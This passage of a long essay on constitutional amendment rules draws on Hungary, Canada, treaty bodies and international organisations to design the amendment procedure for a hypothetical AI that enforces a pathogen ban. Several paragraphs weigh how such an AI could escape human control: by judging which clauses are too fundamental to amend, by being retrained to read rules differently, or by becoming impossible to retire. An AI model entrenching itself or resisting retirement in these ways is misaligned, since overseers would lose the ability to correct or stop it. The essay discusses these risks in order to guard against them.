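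Japan fitted badly because it had no amendments, although its score was about 3, against about 5 for the United States. Other scholars built their own indexes, and these often disagree. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton (2014) compared several and found that only three pairs correlated above 0.5 and one pair correlated negatively. They proposed that a country's "amendment culture", its shared attitude to changing the constitution, matters more than the amendment rule. They measured this culture by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. That measure predicted the amendment rate better than the features of the procedure did, and higher voting thresholds went with slightly more amendments.

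Tsebelis thinks the measure is misleading. Democracies that replace their constitutions usually copy the old amendment rule into the new one, so a steady rate of amendment may reflect a steady rule rather than a steady culture. He built a simpler index of how strict the rules are, and its latest version covers 103 democracies. The index adds up the share of votes that an amendment needs in each body. A referendum adds 0.5, a second chamber counts only to the extent that its party make-up differs from the first, and minor hurdles such as a waiting period add 0.01 each. Amendments were reliably rare under strict rules, but under loose rules some countries amended often and others hardly ever, so a strict rule can prevent change while a loose one only permits it. This pattern was clearest for the amendments that country experts rated most significant.

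| Constitution | What an amendment needs | Score on Tsebelis's index | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1947 | Two-thirds of each house, then a referendum | 1.32 | None in its first 75 years |
| Australia, 1901 | Parliament, then a majority of voters nationally and in four of six states | 1.09 | 8 of 45 proposals passed by 2023 |
| Alabama, 1901 | Three-fifths of each house, then a referendum | Not scored | Nearly 1,000 by 2022 |
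| Norway, 1814 | A proposal before an election, then two-thirds of the next parliament | 0.68 | Hundreds |
| Hungary, 2011 | Two-thirds of a single house | 0.68 | 17 by July 2026 |

Alabama has amended its constitution far more often than Australia, even though adding up the steps in Alabama's amendment rule as Tsebelis does gives a difficulty score of at least 1.1, about the same as Australia's. The difference is mostly due to what the two constitutions cover. Alabama's gave counties so little power over their own affairs that a county wanting to permit bingo often needed a constitutional amendment, and most of the state's amendments are of this local kind. Deeper changes were not easy under the same rule. In 2004 and again in 2012, voters refused to delete an unenforceable clause requiring separate schools for Black and white children, and it stayed in the text until 2022.

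Australian voters have rejected most proposed amendments. Of the 37 that failed, 32 did not win a national majority, so the additional requirement of majorities in four states decided only five. Japan's constitution is short and leaves a great deal to ordinary law, and the country's governments have reinterpreted what it does say. In 2014 the cabinet decided that Article 9, which renounces war, allows Japan to help defend an ally under attack.

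As Alabama's constitution shows, much of the pressure on an amendment rule comes from detail that did not need to be in the founding text. If the pathogen ban's mandate listed every organism, its members would be amending it constantly, and they might then loosen the amendment rule for the whole mandate just to keep the list current.

### How governments entrench themselves by lawful amendment

The obvious danger of a loose amendment rule is that a government will use it to stay in office. *Abusive Constitutionalism* (Landau 2013) gave its name to the practice of amending or replacing a constitution to make a state much less democratic. Few would-be autocrats now need a coup, because they can still hold elections, pack the courts lawfully and rewrite the rules so that the opposition finds it very hard to win.

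Hungary is the standard case. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz won about 53% of the vote, which the electoral system turned into 68% of the seats, more than the two-thirds of the single chamber needed to amend the constitution. Another provision required four-fifths of the members to approve the procedure for writing a new constitution, but this requirement did not cover the provision's own repeal. Fidesz repealed it with a two-thirds vote, which the legal scholar Andrew Arato objected to in I-CONnect's *Arato on Constitution Making in Hungary and the 4/5 Rule*. Parliament adopted the new Fundamental Law in April 2011.

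Fidesz then made its own choices hard to reverse. It moved parts of tax and pension policy into laws that only two-thirds of parliament could change. It also put loyalists into long-term posts from which they could veto what later governments did (Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele, *Hungary's Illiberal Turn*, 2012). In 2013, after the Constitutional Court had repeatedly ruled against it, Fidesz amended the Fundamental Law to bar the court from reviewing the content of amendments.

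In April 2026 Péter Magyar's party Tisza defeated Fidesz and inherited these tools. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, points out that the result closely mirrors the previous election. Tisza won 70% of the seats with 54% of the vote, and in 2022 Fidesz had won 68% with the same share. In June the new parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office and applied the limit retroactively, which rules out Orbán's return (OSW, *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier*, 2026). In July it passed a further amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting. This ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Magyar regarded as Orbán's puppet, and barred anyone who had sat in parliament for twelve years from standing again.

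Fidesz argued before the Constitutional Court that a majority elected for one term does not embody the timeless will of the people and cannot claim an unlimited power to write the constitution. The court rejected the challenge on 17 August because it had no power to examine an amendment's content. 444's *Minden fideszes beadványt elkaszált az Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) notes that Fidesz itself had written this limit.

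Hungarians disagree about whether this is abuse or repair. Human Rights Watch compared the amendment to the Fidesz era. András Baka lost his post as head of the Supreme Court in 2011, when Fidesz cut his term short. He told reporters that such measures would be unacceptable in a working constitutional state, but that Orbán's Hungary had been a captured state (Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar*). Parliament elected Baka president in August. Dixon and Landau (2022) observe in *Healing Liberal Democracies* that governments erode and restore democracies by the same mechanisms, including amendment.

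Requiring a four-fifths majority for every amendment would have helped in 2011, because Fidesz could not have acted alone. Poland offers some support for this. Its ruling nationalists filled the constitutional court by ordinary means, but in 2020 they lacked the two-thirds majority they needed to extend the president's term by two years. Yet a four-fifths rule would also have stopped Tisza in 2026, because once a faction has captured an institution, a strict rule makes the capture harder to undo.

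Norway's experience suggests a different remedy. Norway has the same score as Hungary on Tsebelis's index, but nothing comparable has happened there. It has elected its parliament proportionally since 1919, and no party has come close to two-thirds of the seats in that time. An election must also take place between the proposal of an amendment and the vote on it, so a government that wins one landslide cannot rewrite the constitution before facing voters again. Tisza says it will pass a more proportional electoral law within two years, so that any single party is unlikely to win two-thirds again (Info.sk's *Éra Viktora Orbána sa už nezopakuje!*). That would be an improvement, but it would also make whatever Tisza has put into the constitution by then much harder to remove.

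### What carries over to a governing AI

The survival figures do not carry over directly to a governing AI. Most of the strict constitutions in the Elkins study ended before age 50 because people suspended them or replaced them without permission. A faithful AI enforcer would stop those people, so a strict mandate might last for centuries even if nobody still wanted it. The 13% figure is more useful as a warning about how often people in a changing society stop tolerating a text they can't easily amend, although wars and coups account for some of those endings.

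Elkins and colleagues treat formal amendment and judicial reinterpretation as partial substitutes, and they expect a constitution that lacks both to fail when circumstances change. They also think a strict text suits a society where technology changes slowly. A governing AI would probably face fast technical change and have very little reinterpretation. Formal amendment would then have to make the kinds of changes that courts in the United States and cabinets in Japan make by reinterpretation. This is a strong reason to make the AI's amendment rule looser than that of a comparable human constitution.

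Better enforcement also favors a moderate threshold. A promise in a human constitution can fail because a later majority amends it or because officials ignore it. Founders who fear that officials will ignore it may set a very high threshold for amendment, hoping that the text will at least remain a clear standard. If an AI reliably applied the text, members would need protection only against amendment, and a moderate threshold could give a minority more security than a very high one gives it now. This argument fails if the AI ignores its mandate, but a high threshold would not help then either, because the AI would ignore an entrenched clause too.

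However much amendment culture matters for countries, it offers a drafter little help. A new mandate has no predecessor to inherit habits from, and sixty states would each bring different ones. Judging by Australia's voters, a usable amendment rule may go unused, so a moderately loose rule need not lead to constant change.

Abuse, on the other hand, could be worse than in Hungary. Orbán's opponents needed sixteen years and a landslide to remove him, but elections still took place and officials accepted the result. If a bloc in the pathogen ban held enough votes for a single month and used them to raise the amendment threshold to 95%, the AI would enforce the new threshold for as long as it ran. A delay protects against abuse better than a very high threshold does. For example, an amendment could require two votes several years apart, with national elections in between. This would frustrate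 a temporary majority without giving a small group a permanent veto. It would be too slow for emergencies, so the members would need a quicker way to add a newly discovered pathogen to the list.

The difficulty of an amendment should depend on how hard its effects are to reverse, not on how important its subject sounds. If the members take an organism off the list and a laboratory publishes the method for making it, putting the organism back achieves little. If they give the AI control of the power supply to its own data centres, they may never get it back. Adding an organism by mistake prevents some research, but the members can correct it the following year. Making amendment harder is not always the cautious choice, however, because leaving a rule unchanged can also have irreversible effects. Patients die while a useful treatment stays banned, and members who could have retired an AI in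 its tenth year may be unable to do so in its thirtieth.

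## Dividing the mandate into layers and giving each its own amendment route

If changes whose effects are harder to reverse should be harder to make, a single amendment threshold will suit few of the mandate's provisions. The pathogen ban's mandate, for example, would contain the scientific name of a virus, the AI's power to close a laboratory, a promise never to build biological weapons, and the rule for changing all of these. Drafters can sort such provisions into four layers, each with its own amendment route.

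### What belongs in each layer

Technical definitions form the lowest layer. They include the list of banned organisms, the length of DNA sequence that prompts a check, and the amount of a virus that a vaccine maker may keep. If changing them takes years, a newly built virus stays legal in the meantime, and hospitals go without a harmless strain listed by mistake. But if a few officials can change them in a week, those officials can use the list to make policy. For example, they could shut down one country's drug industry by listing a yeast it depends on, without any member voting to do so. Drafters can limit this by putting the test for listing in a higher layer. The test might allow an entry only if the organism can spread between people and kill a certain share of those it infects.

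The next layer covers operating powers, such as reading order books, sending inspection robots and imposing penalties. If members can hardly ever change these, the AI keeps using methods that smugglers have learned to evade, and nobody can withdraw a power it has used badly. If change is easy, the AI accumulates powers, since access to hospital records may look like a small step after access to order books, and access to private messages a small step after that. Requiring fewer votes to remove a power than to grant one would slow this, but it would also let a minority take away the powers the AI needs to enforce the ban. It would be safer to let a smaller group suspend a power for a few months while the full membership decides whether to remove it.

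Basic purposes and rights include the ban itself and guarantees such as a hearing before human judges for anyone the AI penalises. A frightened majority could remove a guarantee that is too easy to change, but a purpose clause that is too hard to change preserves the founders' mistakes about science and morals. For example, founders who banned "engineered viruses" a generation ago would have outlawed the engineered herpes virus that doctors now use to treat some skin cancers.

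The top layer is the amendment rule. It has to be hard enough to change that it protects the layers beneath it, but not so hard that any advantage it gives a founding member becomes permanent.

Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, develops a two-layer version for software agents that run buildings. In an invented example, the tenants' agent can let an office warm to 27°C, one degree above its usual limit, just by logging its consent. A second limit, of 28°C, protects people outside the agreement, and changing it requires notice, the consent of every class of party, and human approval. The operator's agent proposes to save 150 kilowatts by cooling the building less, but a separate checking program calculates that the top floor could reach 28.5°C and blocks the command. A revised plan that saves 120 kilowatts and would reach at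 most 27.9°C is allowed. The agents can therefore make everyday changes quickly without bargaining away other people's protection. Ghoroghi presents this as a research agenda and leaves open how difficult amendment should be at each level.

### Fast routes for technical changes

Treaties have used layers for decades. Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had accepted it. According to *Conventions*, published by the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, governments adopted amendments six times between 1966 and 1973, but none gathered enough acceptances to take effect. A government that never got round to ratifying an amendment held it back as much as one that opposed it.

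The 1974 version reversed the default for most of its technical annex, so that silence now counts as consent, a rule lawyers call tacit acceptance. The IMO circulates a proposal for at least six months, and then two-thirds of the governments voting in its safety committee can adopt it. Governments then have a set period, normally two years and never less than one, to object. The amendment fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors own half the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise, six months after that period ends, it binds every government except the objectors, according to the treaty text on the legal database i-law. The IMO reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

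Changes to the convention's articles and the annex's first chapter still need express acceptance, and they bind only the governments that accept them. Amendments to the IMO's founding treaty also still need express acceptance, which is slow. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* records that an amendment to three of the treaty's articles, adopted in November 1993, took effect in November 2002.

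The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) goes further and binds even the parties that vote against a technical change. If the parties want to cut production of a chemical the treaty already controls, they can make what it calls an adjustment:

1. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before they meet.
2. At the meeting, the parties try to reach consensus.
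3. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. It binds every party six months after official notice, unless the decision sets another date.

Adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. Between 1990 and 2018 the parties made adjustments at seven meetings and adopted amendments at five. The 1987 text required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 cut the limit to zero from 1996, with exceptions for essential uses.

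The parties could not use adjustments to change the voting rule for adjustments. That rule originally required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The industrial countries used most of these chemicals, so together they could veto an adjustment. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) shows that the parties used a full amendment to replace this test with the two separate majorities.

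Changes to the list of banned pathogens should bind every member, as in the Montreal model, rather than allow opt-outs, as in the shipping model. A ship built to last year's fire code mostly endangers its own crew, but a member that opted out of the ban on one virus could host the laboratory that releases it. The Montreal division between old and new substances suits the ban less well, because the ban's most urgent changes will be new entries. A scientific panel could list an organism at once for a year, after which the entry would lapse unless the members confirmed it. Removing an organism could take longer, because a removal is harder to reverse.

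People are also tempted to use a fast route for bigger changes. In April 2025, IMO members approved a draft rule to limit the greenhouse gases from ships' fuel and put a price on emissions above the limit. The drafters wrote it as an amendment to the technical annex of a pollution treaty, so it could take effect by tacit acceptance. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), from a shipowners' association, notes that some governments thought a fund collecting large sums went beyond the treaty's purpose, although the IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could put it there. At the October meeting called to adopt the rule, the United States proposed express acceptance instead, which could delay the rule by years, according to Argus Media. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn before anyone voted on the procedure, and the members adjourned for a year.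 On 4 December 2026 they put off the decision again, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

Both sides had a case: the rule mattered far more than a usual technical change, but its opponents also knew that the slower procedure might block it. A mandate therefore needs to specify in advance who decides which layer a proposal belongs to, and by what test. Otherwise members will fight over the procedure whenever they disagree about the substance. The AI should not classify proposals that concern its own powers.

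### Canada's five formulas

Canada has sorted its whole constitution in this way since 1982. The Government of Canada's *The Constitution Acts 1867 to 1982* sets out five formulas:

| What the amendment concerns | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Most matters, including the powers of the Senate | Parliament and seven of the ten provinces, with at least half the population |
| The monarchy, the composition of the Supreme Court and the formulas themselves | Parliament and all ten provinces |
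| Some provinces only, for example a shared boundary | Parliament and those provinces |
| The federal executive or the houses of Parliament, with exceptions | Parliament alone |
| A province's own constitution, with exceptions | That province's legislature |

Several provisions prevent one body from holding up the rest. If the Senate has not approved an amendment after 180 days, the House of Commons can bypass it by voting again. Under the general formula, a province can opt out of an amendment that reduces its powers, and it gets compensation if those powers concern education or culture.

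The narrow routes have worked better than the broad ones. The Government of Canada's *The Canadian Constitution* lists eight amendments from 1983 to 2001. Only the first, on Aboriginal rights, used the general formula, and each of the other seven concerned a single province. The Meech Lake Accord of 1987, a broader attempt at reform, combined changes that needed all ten provinces with changes under the general formula, which has a three-year deadline. The whole package therefore needed every province's approval within three years, and it failed in June 1990 when Manitoba and Newfoundland had not approved it. A mandate could require members to vote separately on the parts of a proposal that belong to different layers, although this would make it harder for negotiators to trade one part for another.

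No amendment has changed the five formulas since 1982, but in 1996 Parliament made the general formula stricter in practice through an ordinary law. The Government of Canada's *An Act respecting constitutional amendments* (1996) forbids ministers to propose many amendments until Ontario, Quebec, British Columbia and enough of the other provinces have consented. Parliament can repeal the Act by an ordinary vote, but while it stands, it in effect gives named provinces vetoes. Adding those vetoes to the constitution would have required the consent of all ten provinces. A mandate that protects its amendment rule therefore also has to cover who may put a proposal to a vote.

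### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions make a few principles unamendable. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that affect human dignity, the basic principles of democracy and the rule of law, or the country's division into states. Its drafters remembered March 1933, when the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The act got the two-thirds majority required for a constitutional change after the government had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies and stationed stormtroopers in the hall.

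Germany's Constitutional Court decides whether an amendment breaks Article 79(3), and in 1970 and 2004 it upheld amendments that widened surveillance. India's constitution lists no unamendable principles, but in 1973 the Supreme Court decided by seven votes to six that Parliament could not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". During Indira Gandhi's emergency, Parliament passed an amendment declaring that its amending power had no limits. The court struck down that declaration in 1980.

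The Indian court can use its power over amendments to protect its own position. In 2015 it struck down an amendment, passed almost unanimously by Parliament, that would have given politicians and other outsiders a role in choosing senior judges. The court held that judicial independence was part of the basic structure, and its judges kept control of appointments to their own bench. A governing AI could protect itself by the same reasoning if it decided which provisions were too fundamental to amend. It would be better to leave that decision to a human court whose members serve limited terms and apply a fixed list of protected provisions.

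Unamendable clauses in human constitutions are also less permanent than they sound. Article 146 of Germany's Basic Law allows the German people to replace the Basic Law with a constitution they freely adopt. Portugal's 1976 constitution protected collective ownership of the main means of production from amendment, but in 1989 the Portuguese parliament removed that principle from the protected list. Two successive amendments might someday end the equal vote of American states in the Senate in a similar way, the first by removing its protection and the second by changing the vote itself.

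A drafter can close this gap by making the protective clause cover itself, but if an AI enforces it faithfully, the clause could be permanent, unlike Portugal's. This is a strong reason to make very few clauses unamendable. The best candidate is the members' power to amend the mandate and retire the AI, because protecting that power keeps every other question open. Even then, the drafters should protect the existence of a workable route and leave its exact figures amendable in case they prove unworkable.

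### Whether an amendment rule can replace itself

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in a 1969 article that there is something illogical about using an amendment rule to change itself. Suppose the mandate says that members can change it only by a two-thirds vote, and two-thirds of them vote to replace that rule with one that allows changes only by a four-fifths vote. The new rule seems to get its authority from the old one. But the two rules contradict each other, and the conclusion of a valid deduction cannot contradict a premise. Ross also thought that a rule could not meaningfully refer to itself.

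Ross supposed that an unwritten rule stands above the written one, rather than concluding that such amendments are void. The unwritten rule requires people to obey the authority named in the amendment clause until that authority names a successor, and then to obey the successor. The drawback of this solution is that nobody enacted the highest rule and nobody can change it.

A simpler reply is that the two-thirds rule applies until the amendment takes effect and the four-fifths rule applies afterwards, so no one has to follow both at once. The new rule then gets its authority from one that no longer exists, but laws routinely stay in force after the parliaments that passed them are gone.

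The American philosopher Peter Suber took a third view in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). He accepted that the contradiction is real if law is a system of deductions, but argued that law is not such a system and that a self-amendment is valid because officials and citizens accept it as valid. Ross's own country, Denmark, is a good example. A constitutional reform failed there in 1939 because only about 44.5% of the electorate voted for it, and 45% was required. In 1953 enough voters approved a new constitution that lowered the requirement to 40%, and Danes have lived under that constitution ever since.

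The reply from acceptance may not apply to a governing AI. When lawyers dispute an amendment, people eventually settle the matter by how they behave, but an AI that enforces the mandate by its own reading could refuse to recognise a new rule that everyone else had accepted. The founders can easily address this by stating in the mandate that the amendment rule applies to itself and that a new rule replaces the old one from a given date, and by testing whether the AI understands this before they sign.

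The greater practical risk is that a coalition can use the amendment rule to get around a protection. Suppose that removing the right to a hearing requires 80% of the votes, but changing the amendment rule requires only 60%. A coalition with 60% can first lower the 80% requirement to 60% and then remove the right. The right is therefore only as secure as the lower threshold makes it. Fidesz used this kind of gap when it repealed Hungary's four-fifths requirement with a two-thirds vote.

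The amendment rule therefore has to be at least as hard to change as the most protected clause it governs. Canada meets this condition by requiring unanimity to change its amending formulas, and has been unable to change them as a result. A less rigid solution is to require any change of threshold to meet both the old threshold and the new one. Lowering a threshold from 80% to 60% would then take 80%, and raising one from 60% to 95% would take 95%, so a temporary majority could not win a vote and then make the result almost irreversible. Moving a clause to a lower layer should count as lowering its threshold.

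Software changes can also bypass the amendment process. Ghoroghi warns that entrenchment gives no protection if somebody can secretly alter the system that enforces the rules, and recommends keeping the rules as code with a public record of every change. That would help with ordinary programs, but a governing AI's behaviour also depends on its training. If engineers retrained the AI to read "pathogen" more narrowly, they would have amended the ban without changing its text. An update that changes how the AI applies a protected clause should therefore go through the same route as an amendment to that clause.

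### Delay as a safeguard

Besides setting a high threshold so that more people must agree, an amendment route can include a delay so that they must agree for longer. The mildest form of delay is a notice period, such as the Montreal Protocol's six months, which gives a small government time to find out what a proposal would cost it. Under Canada's general formula, an amendment can't take effect within a year of the first vote unless every province has already voted on it.

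Canada's three-year deadline is useful for a different reason. It ensures that the consents are given in roughly the same period. The US Congress set no deadline when it proposed what became the Twenty-seventh Amendment in 1789. The states finished ratifying it in 1992, and the count included ratifications from George Washington's presidency.

A stronger safeguard is to require two votes on the same text with an election between them, as Sweden's parliament does. The sixty member states hold elections at different times, so the pathogen ban would need a cruder rule, such as a gap of five years between votes, which is long enough for a national election in most democracies. In a member state without free elections, the second vote would probably just repeat the first.

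A change can also take effect long after its adoption. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment, for example, a law changing the pay of members of Congress has no effect until after the next House election, so representatives who vote for a rise must face the voters before they receive it. A longer delay makes it harder for anyone to tell who will gain. Ghoroghi takes this idea from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who argued in 1962 that people who disagree about outcomes may still agree on rules if they are uncertain of their own future positions. A proposal to base IMF votes on each member's output in 2024 would probably have alarmed the established powers less in 2000 than in 2020, when China's rise had made it clear who would benefit.

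Delay works only for advantages that are hard to predict. India and Luxembourg both know that India will still have far more people in twenty years, so a delay would not make either impartial about whether population should count. Members who discover during the delay that they will lose from the change will also try to cancel it, so repealing it should be as hard as adopting it. Long delays are even riskier when AI is advancing quickly, because a limit on the AI's powers that starts in ten years may come too late to enforce. Stopping an AI that is doing serious harm needs an emergency route with no delay.

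### Leaving some decisions for later

Founders can avoid some amendments by deciding less at the start. In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe looks for legal tools that would let an agreement made before advanced AI keep its purpose afterwards. Its founders cannot list all the possible futures, let alone know which will arrive, and the actual one may be quite unlike anything they know. O'Keefe proposes binding the parties now to certain decisions that they or others will make later, within limits set in advance.

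The five tools fit different layers of a mandate. For technical definitions, the parties can let an independent expert make a binding decision. O'Keefe advises naming the body that will choose the expert rather than naming an individual, who may die or acquire a conflict of interest. For operating powers, an option could let members extend inspections to a new kind of laboratory on terms they have already fixed. They can also use a broad standard, such as "no more intrusive than necessary", but there must be criteria for judging whether it has been met. One American court refused to enforce a promise between an author and a publisher to use their "best efforts" to agree on a renewal, because it had no criteria for judging those efforts. Another enforced a duty of "due professional skill" in selling books, because the book trade had its own standards.

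The fourth tool is the legal doctrine that releases parties when circumstances change fundamentally. O'Keefe cites a scholar's finding that no state had ever won a court case using the treaty version of this doctrine, so founders should not count on it to release anyone from a bad mandate.

The last tool, renegotiation, suits basic purposes best, but a duty to negotiate usually doesn't oblige the parties to agree. If one party has become much stronger since the signing, it can also demand better terms. O'Keefe suggests default rules that restore the bargaining position the parties wanted, for example by imposing a heavy penalty on the stronger side if talks fail. The stronger side might still cheat, and *Law-Following AI 3* argues that such agreements would be more dependable if each party's AI obeyed the law and could not, for instance, corrupt the people judging a dispute.

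O'Keefe's default rule has a drawback for a mandate meant to avoid lock-in, because restoring the original bargaining positions can restore the original privileges. A source O'Keefe cites describes colonial governments granting extremely favourable contracts to companies from the ruling country, which newly independent governments later insisted on renegotiating. A clause that preserved the companies' old bargaining power would have preserved those terms. In the pathogen ban, a fairer default would make every member lose something if talks failed. For example, the AI's disputed powers could lapse while the ban itself stayed in force.

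## Saying whose consent is needed without naming any state

Each amendment route in a mandate needs to specify whose agreement counts. A state-neutral rule does this by general criteria, such as population or trade, instead of a list of names like the UN Charter's or a cut-off date like the NPT's. This leaves open which states will meet the criteria in fifty years.

### Exchanging the names

A rule is state-neutral if it treats each country as it did before when two members exchange names and nothing else. If Brazil and Norway, as members of the pathogen ban, swapped names, the country with 213 million people would be called Norway. "Every member with over 100 million people must agree" passes this test because it would still require that country's consent. "Brazil must agree" fails because it would require the smaller country's consent instead.

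A rule is state-neutral if anyone could work out the result from a list that pairs each member's measured characteristics with its vote but leaves out the members' names. Voting theorists call a rule anonymous if exchanging two voters' ballots never changes the result. State neutrality is a weaker condition because it allows a member with a larger population to carry more weight.

A clause can pass this test and still single out one state, because a drafter can describe a state precisely without naming it. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, and its 36-member Council makes most of the decisions. The Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) guarantees a Council seat to the state with the largest economy "on the date of entry into force of the Convention". That date was 16 November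 1994, so the state is the United States. The clause passes because, if the United States and Japan exchanged names, the seat would still go to the country with the largest economy, whatever its name. The United States has never ratified the convention and cannot take the seat, but no other state can ever receive the guarantee.

The same sentence of the agreement guarantees a seat to the largest economy in Eastern Europe, this time without a date. Russia qualifies today, and Poland would replace it if Poland's economy became larger. A drafter can tell the two kinds of criterion apart by applying each to figures from 1980 and 2000 and to invented figures for 2060. If the same state qualifies every time, the criterion effectively names that state. The mandate should also limit which characteristics count, because a drafter could otherwise identify the United States without naming it, as "the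 member whose capital stands on the Potomac".

Even a criterion that passes both checks can favour the powerful if they do the measuring.

| Method | Who measures, and how often | Where members can dispute the result | Whom it favours now, and after a shift in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most advanced" members (IAEA) | The outgoing board, every year | In theory, the International Court of Justice | Nuclear powers; newcomers get seats, but old holders rarely lose them |
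| "Chief industrial importance" (ILO) | The governing body, when it chooses | The conference of all members | Large economies, including some that others have since overtaken |
| Double majority (EU) | The EU's statistics office, every year | The EU's Court of Justice | Populous states, in line with their current population |
| Double majority (Switzerland) | Election officials, at each vote | The Federal Supreme Court | Small cantons, now and later |
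| Separate groups (Seabed Authority) | The assembly, before each election | The assembly | States with a stake in mining, as trade and investment change |
| Automatic formula (US House of Representatives) | The Census Bureau, every ten years | Federal courts | States in proportion to population |
| Random sample of people | Whoever runs the lottery | Wherever the mandate provides | Populous countries, in line with their current population |

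### Members chosen by function

The IAEA, which inspects nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, has a board that designates some of its own successors. Under the 1957 statute, the outgoing board picked the five members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", then the most advanced member in each region that those five did not represent. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) follows the seventy-year argument over these seats. During the drafting, Egypt argued that any country claiming nuclear superiority should have to prove it, but the final text did not say how to measure which countries were most advanced. By 1969 the United States was speaking of "11 de facto permanent members". The vague wording also let the board give Africa's designated seat to Egypt in 1977 instead of apartheid South Africa, whose nuclear industry was well ahead.

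Governments tend to propose whichever criterion suits them. In 1956 Belgium, which then ruled the Congo and its uranium mines, told the drafters that uranium producers had a right to seats. In 1969, nine years after the Congo became independent, Belgium proposed counting nuclear generating capacity instead. A working group in 1988 tried six measures, including population, research capability and contributions to the budget, and concluded that relying on any one of them was futile. In the 1990s an expert group came close to agreeing on a list of criteria, but not on how to weight them.

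One strength of the IAEA's criterion is that it admitted a rising power quickly. When China joined in 1984, the board recommended an additional designated seat for it without discussion, and China took its place that year. Countries without advanced nuclear industries have waited much longer. African, Middle Eastern and South Asian members began asking for more elected seats in 1977, and the membership approved an amendment to expand the board in 1999. The amendment still needs acceptance by two-thirds of all members. Mayhew counts 68 acceptances by 2025 out of a required 120, up from 96 required in 2007. Every state that joins the IAEA and ignores the amendment makes it harder to pass, which is a reason for a mandate to count only the members that respond.

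The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets international standards for working conditions, reserves 10 of the 28 government seats on its Governing Body for "Members of chief industrial importance". Its procedure is better than the IAEA's because an impartial committee considers which members qualify before the Governing Body decides, and any member can appeal to the full conference. India challenged its exclusion from the original list of eight under an earlier version of the procedure, and the League of Nations' Council added it in 1922.

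But the ILO's constitution requires a new list only "as occasion requires", and the Governing Body has rarely drawn one up. South Korea manufactures more than France, Britain or Brazil, which all have reserved seats, yet it has to win an election each time. Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Elected as ILO Governing Body Member for a 3-Year Term* reports that its 2024 win was its sixth since it joined in 1991. In spring 2026 the Governing Body agreed to draw up the list again, asked for a proposal on appointing a committee of experts, and scheduled the decision for November, according to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026).

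ILO members adopted an amendment in 1986 that would abolish the reserved seats. Governments would win nearly all their places through regional elections, and each region's share would depend on its number of states, its population and its economic activity. The amendment takes effect once two-thirds of the members have accepted it, including five of the ten with reserved seats. By the early 2020s well over a hundred members had accepted it, including only two of the ten, India and Italy. *Instrument for the amendment of the Constitution of the International Labour Organisation*, in the Dutch government's treaty register (Verdragenbank), lists Benin's acceptance in December 1986 and none from Brazil or China. Ratification was still incomplete in spring 2026.

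The ten are not simply slow to ratify. A 1997 amendment under the same rule lets the conference cancel obsolete labour treaties. The ILO's *Instrument for the Amendment of the Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1997) records that six of the ten were among the first 73 members to accept it, and it took effect in 2015. A general criterion for a privilege therefore achieves little if amending it requires the consent of the states that hold the privilege. If the pathogen ban gave members with large biotechnology industries a special say, they should have only an ordinary vote on proposals to abolish that privilege.

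### Counting states and people

A double majority avoids special seats. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of the member governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council of the EU, where the governments vote, updates the population figures every year. When Britain left in 2020, each remaining member's share of the population rose automatically. Under the previous system every state had a fixed number of votes, and governments had to bargain over the numbers each time the EU admitted new members. In 2000 they gave Germany and France 29 votes each, although Germany had over 20 million more people.

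Amending the Swiss constitution requires a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. In November 2020, 50.7% of voters approved a proposal to make Swiss companies liable for harm they cause abroad, but it failed because the cantons opposed it by 14.5 votes to 8.5. The half votes come from a clause that fails the name-exchange test because it lists six cantons by name and gives each of them half a vote, mostly because they are halves of older cantons that split. Basel-Stadt has about 200,000 people and half a vote, while Uri has fewer than 40,000 people and a full vote.

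Of the two, only Switzerland uses its double majority for amendments. Changing the EU's treaties requires the consent of every member state. EU governments accept being outvoted on a fishing law but have not accepted this for the rules themselves, so the EU's experience is little evidence that sovereign states would amend a mandate this way. Still, a double majority is the best starting point for most of a mandate. It needs only the number of members and their populations, both of which outsiders can check. The population count also protects large states, while the member count protects small ones.

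### Groups that must each agree

Whose consent is needed can also depend on what members stand to gain or lose. On the Seabed Authority's Council, four seats go to large consumers or importers of the minerals, four to leading investors in seabed mining and four to countries that export the same minerals from mines on land. Developing countries with special interests, such as island states, hold six more, and the remaining eighteen ensure geographical balance. The Council seeks consensus first. If that fails, a decision of substance needs two-thirds of the votes and must not be opposed by a majority in any one "chamber". Each group of four is a chamber, so three of its members can block a decision, and the developing countries in the other two groups together form a fourth.

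Before each election, the International Seabed Authority's assembly lists which countries qualify for the first four groups. It identifies consumers using data from "the last five years for which statistics are available", so the group changes as trade does. Investors qualify by their total spending on seabed mining, so newcomers have to spend more to catch up with early investors. Amendments to the convention's mining rules need consensus in the Council, so the chambers do not control them.

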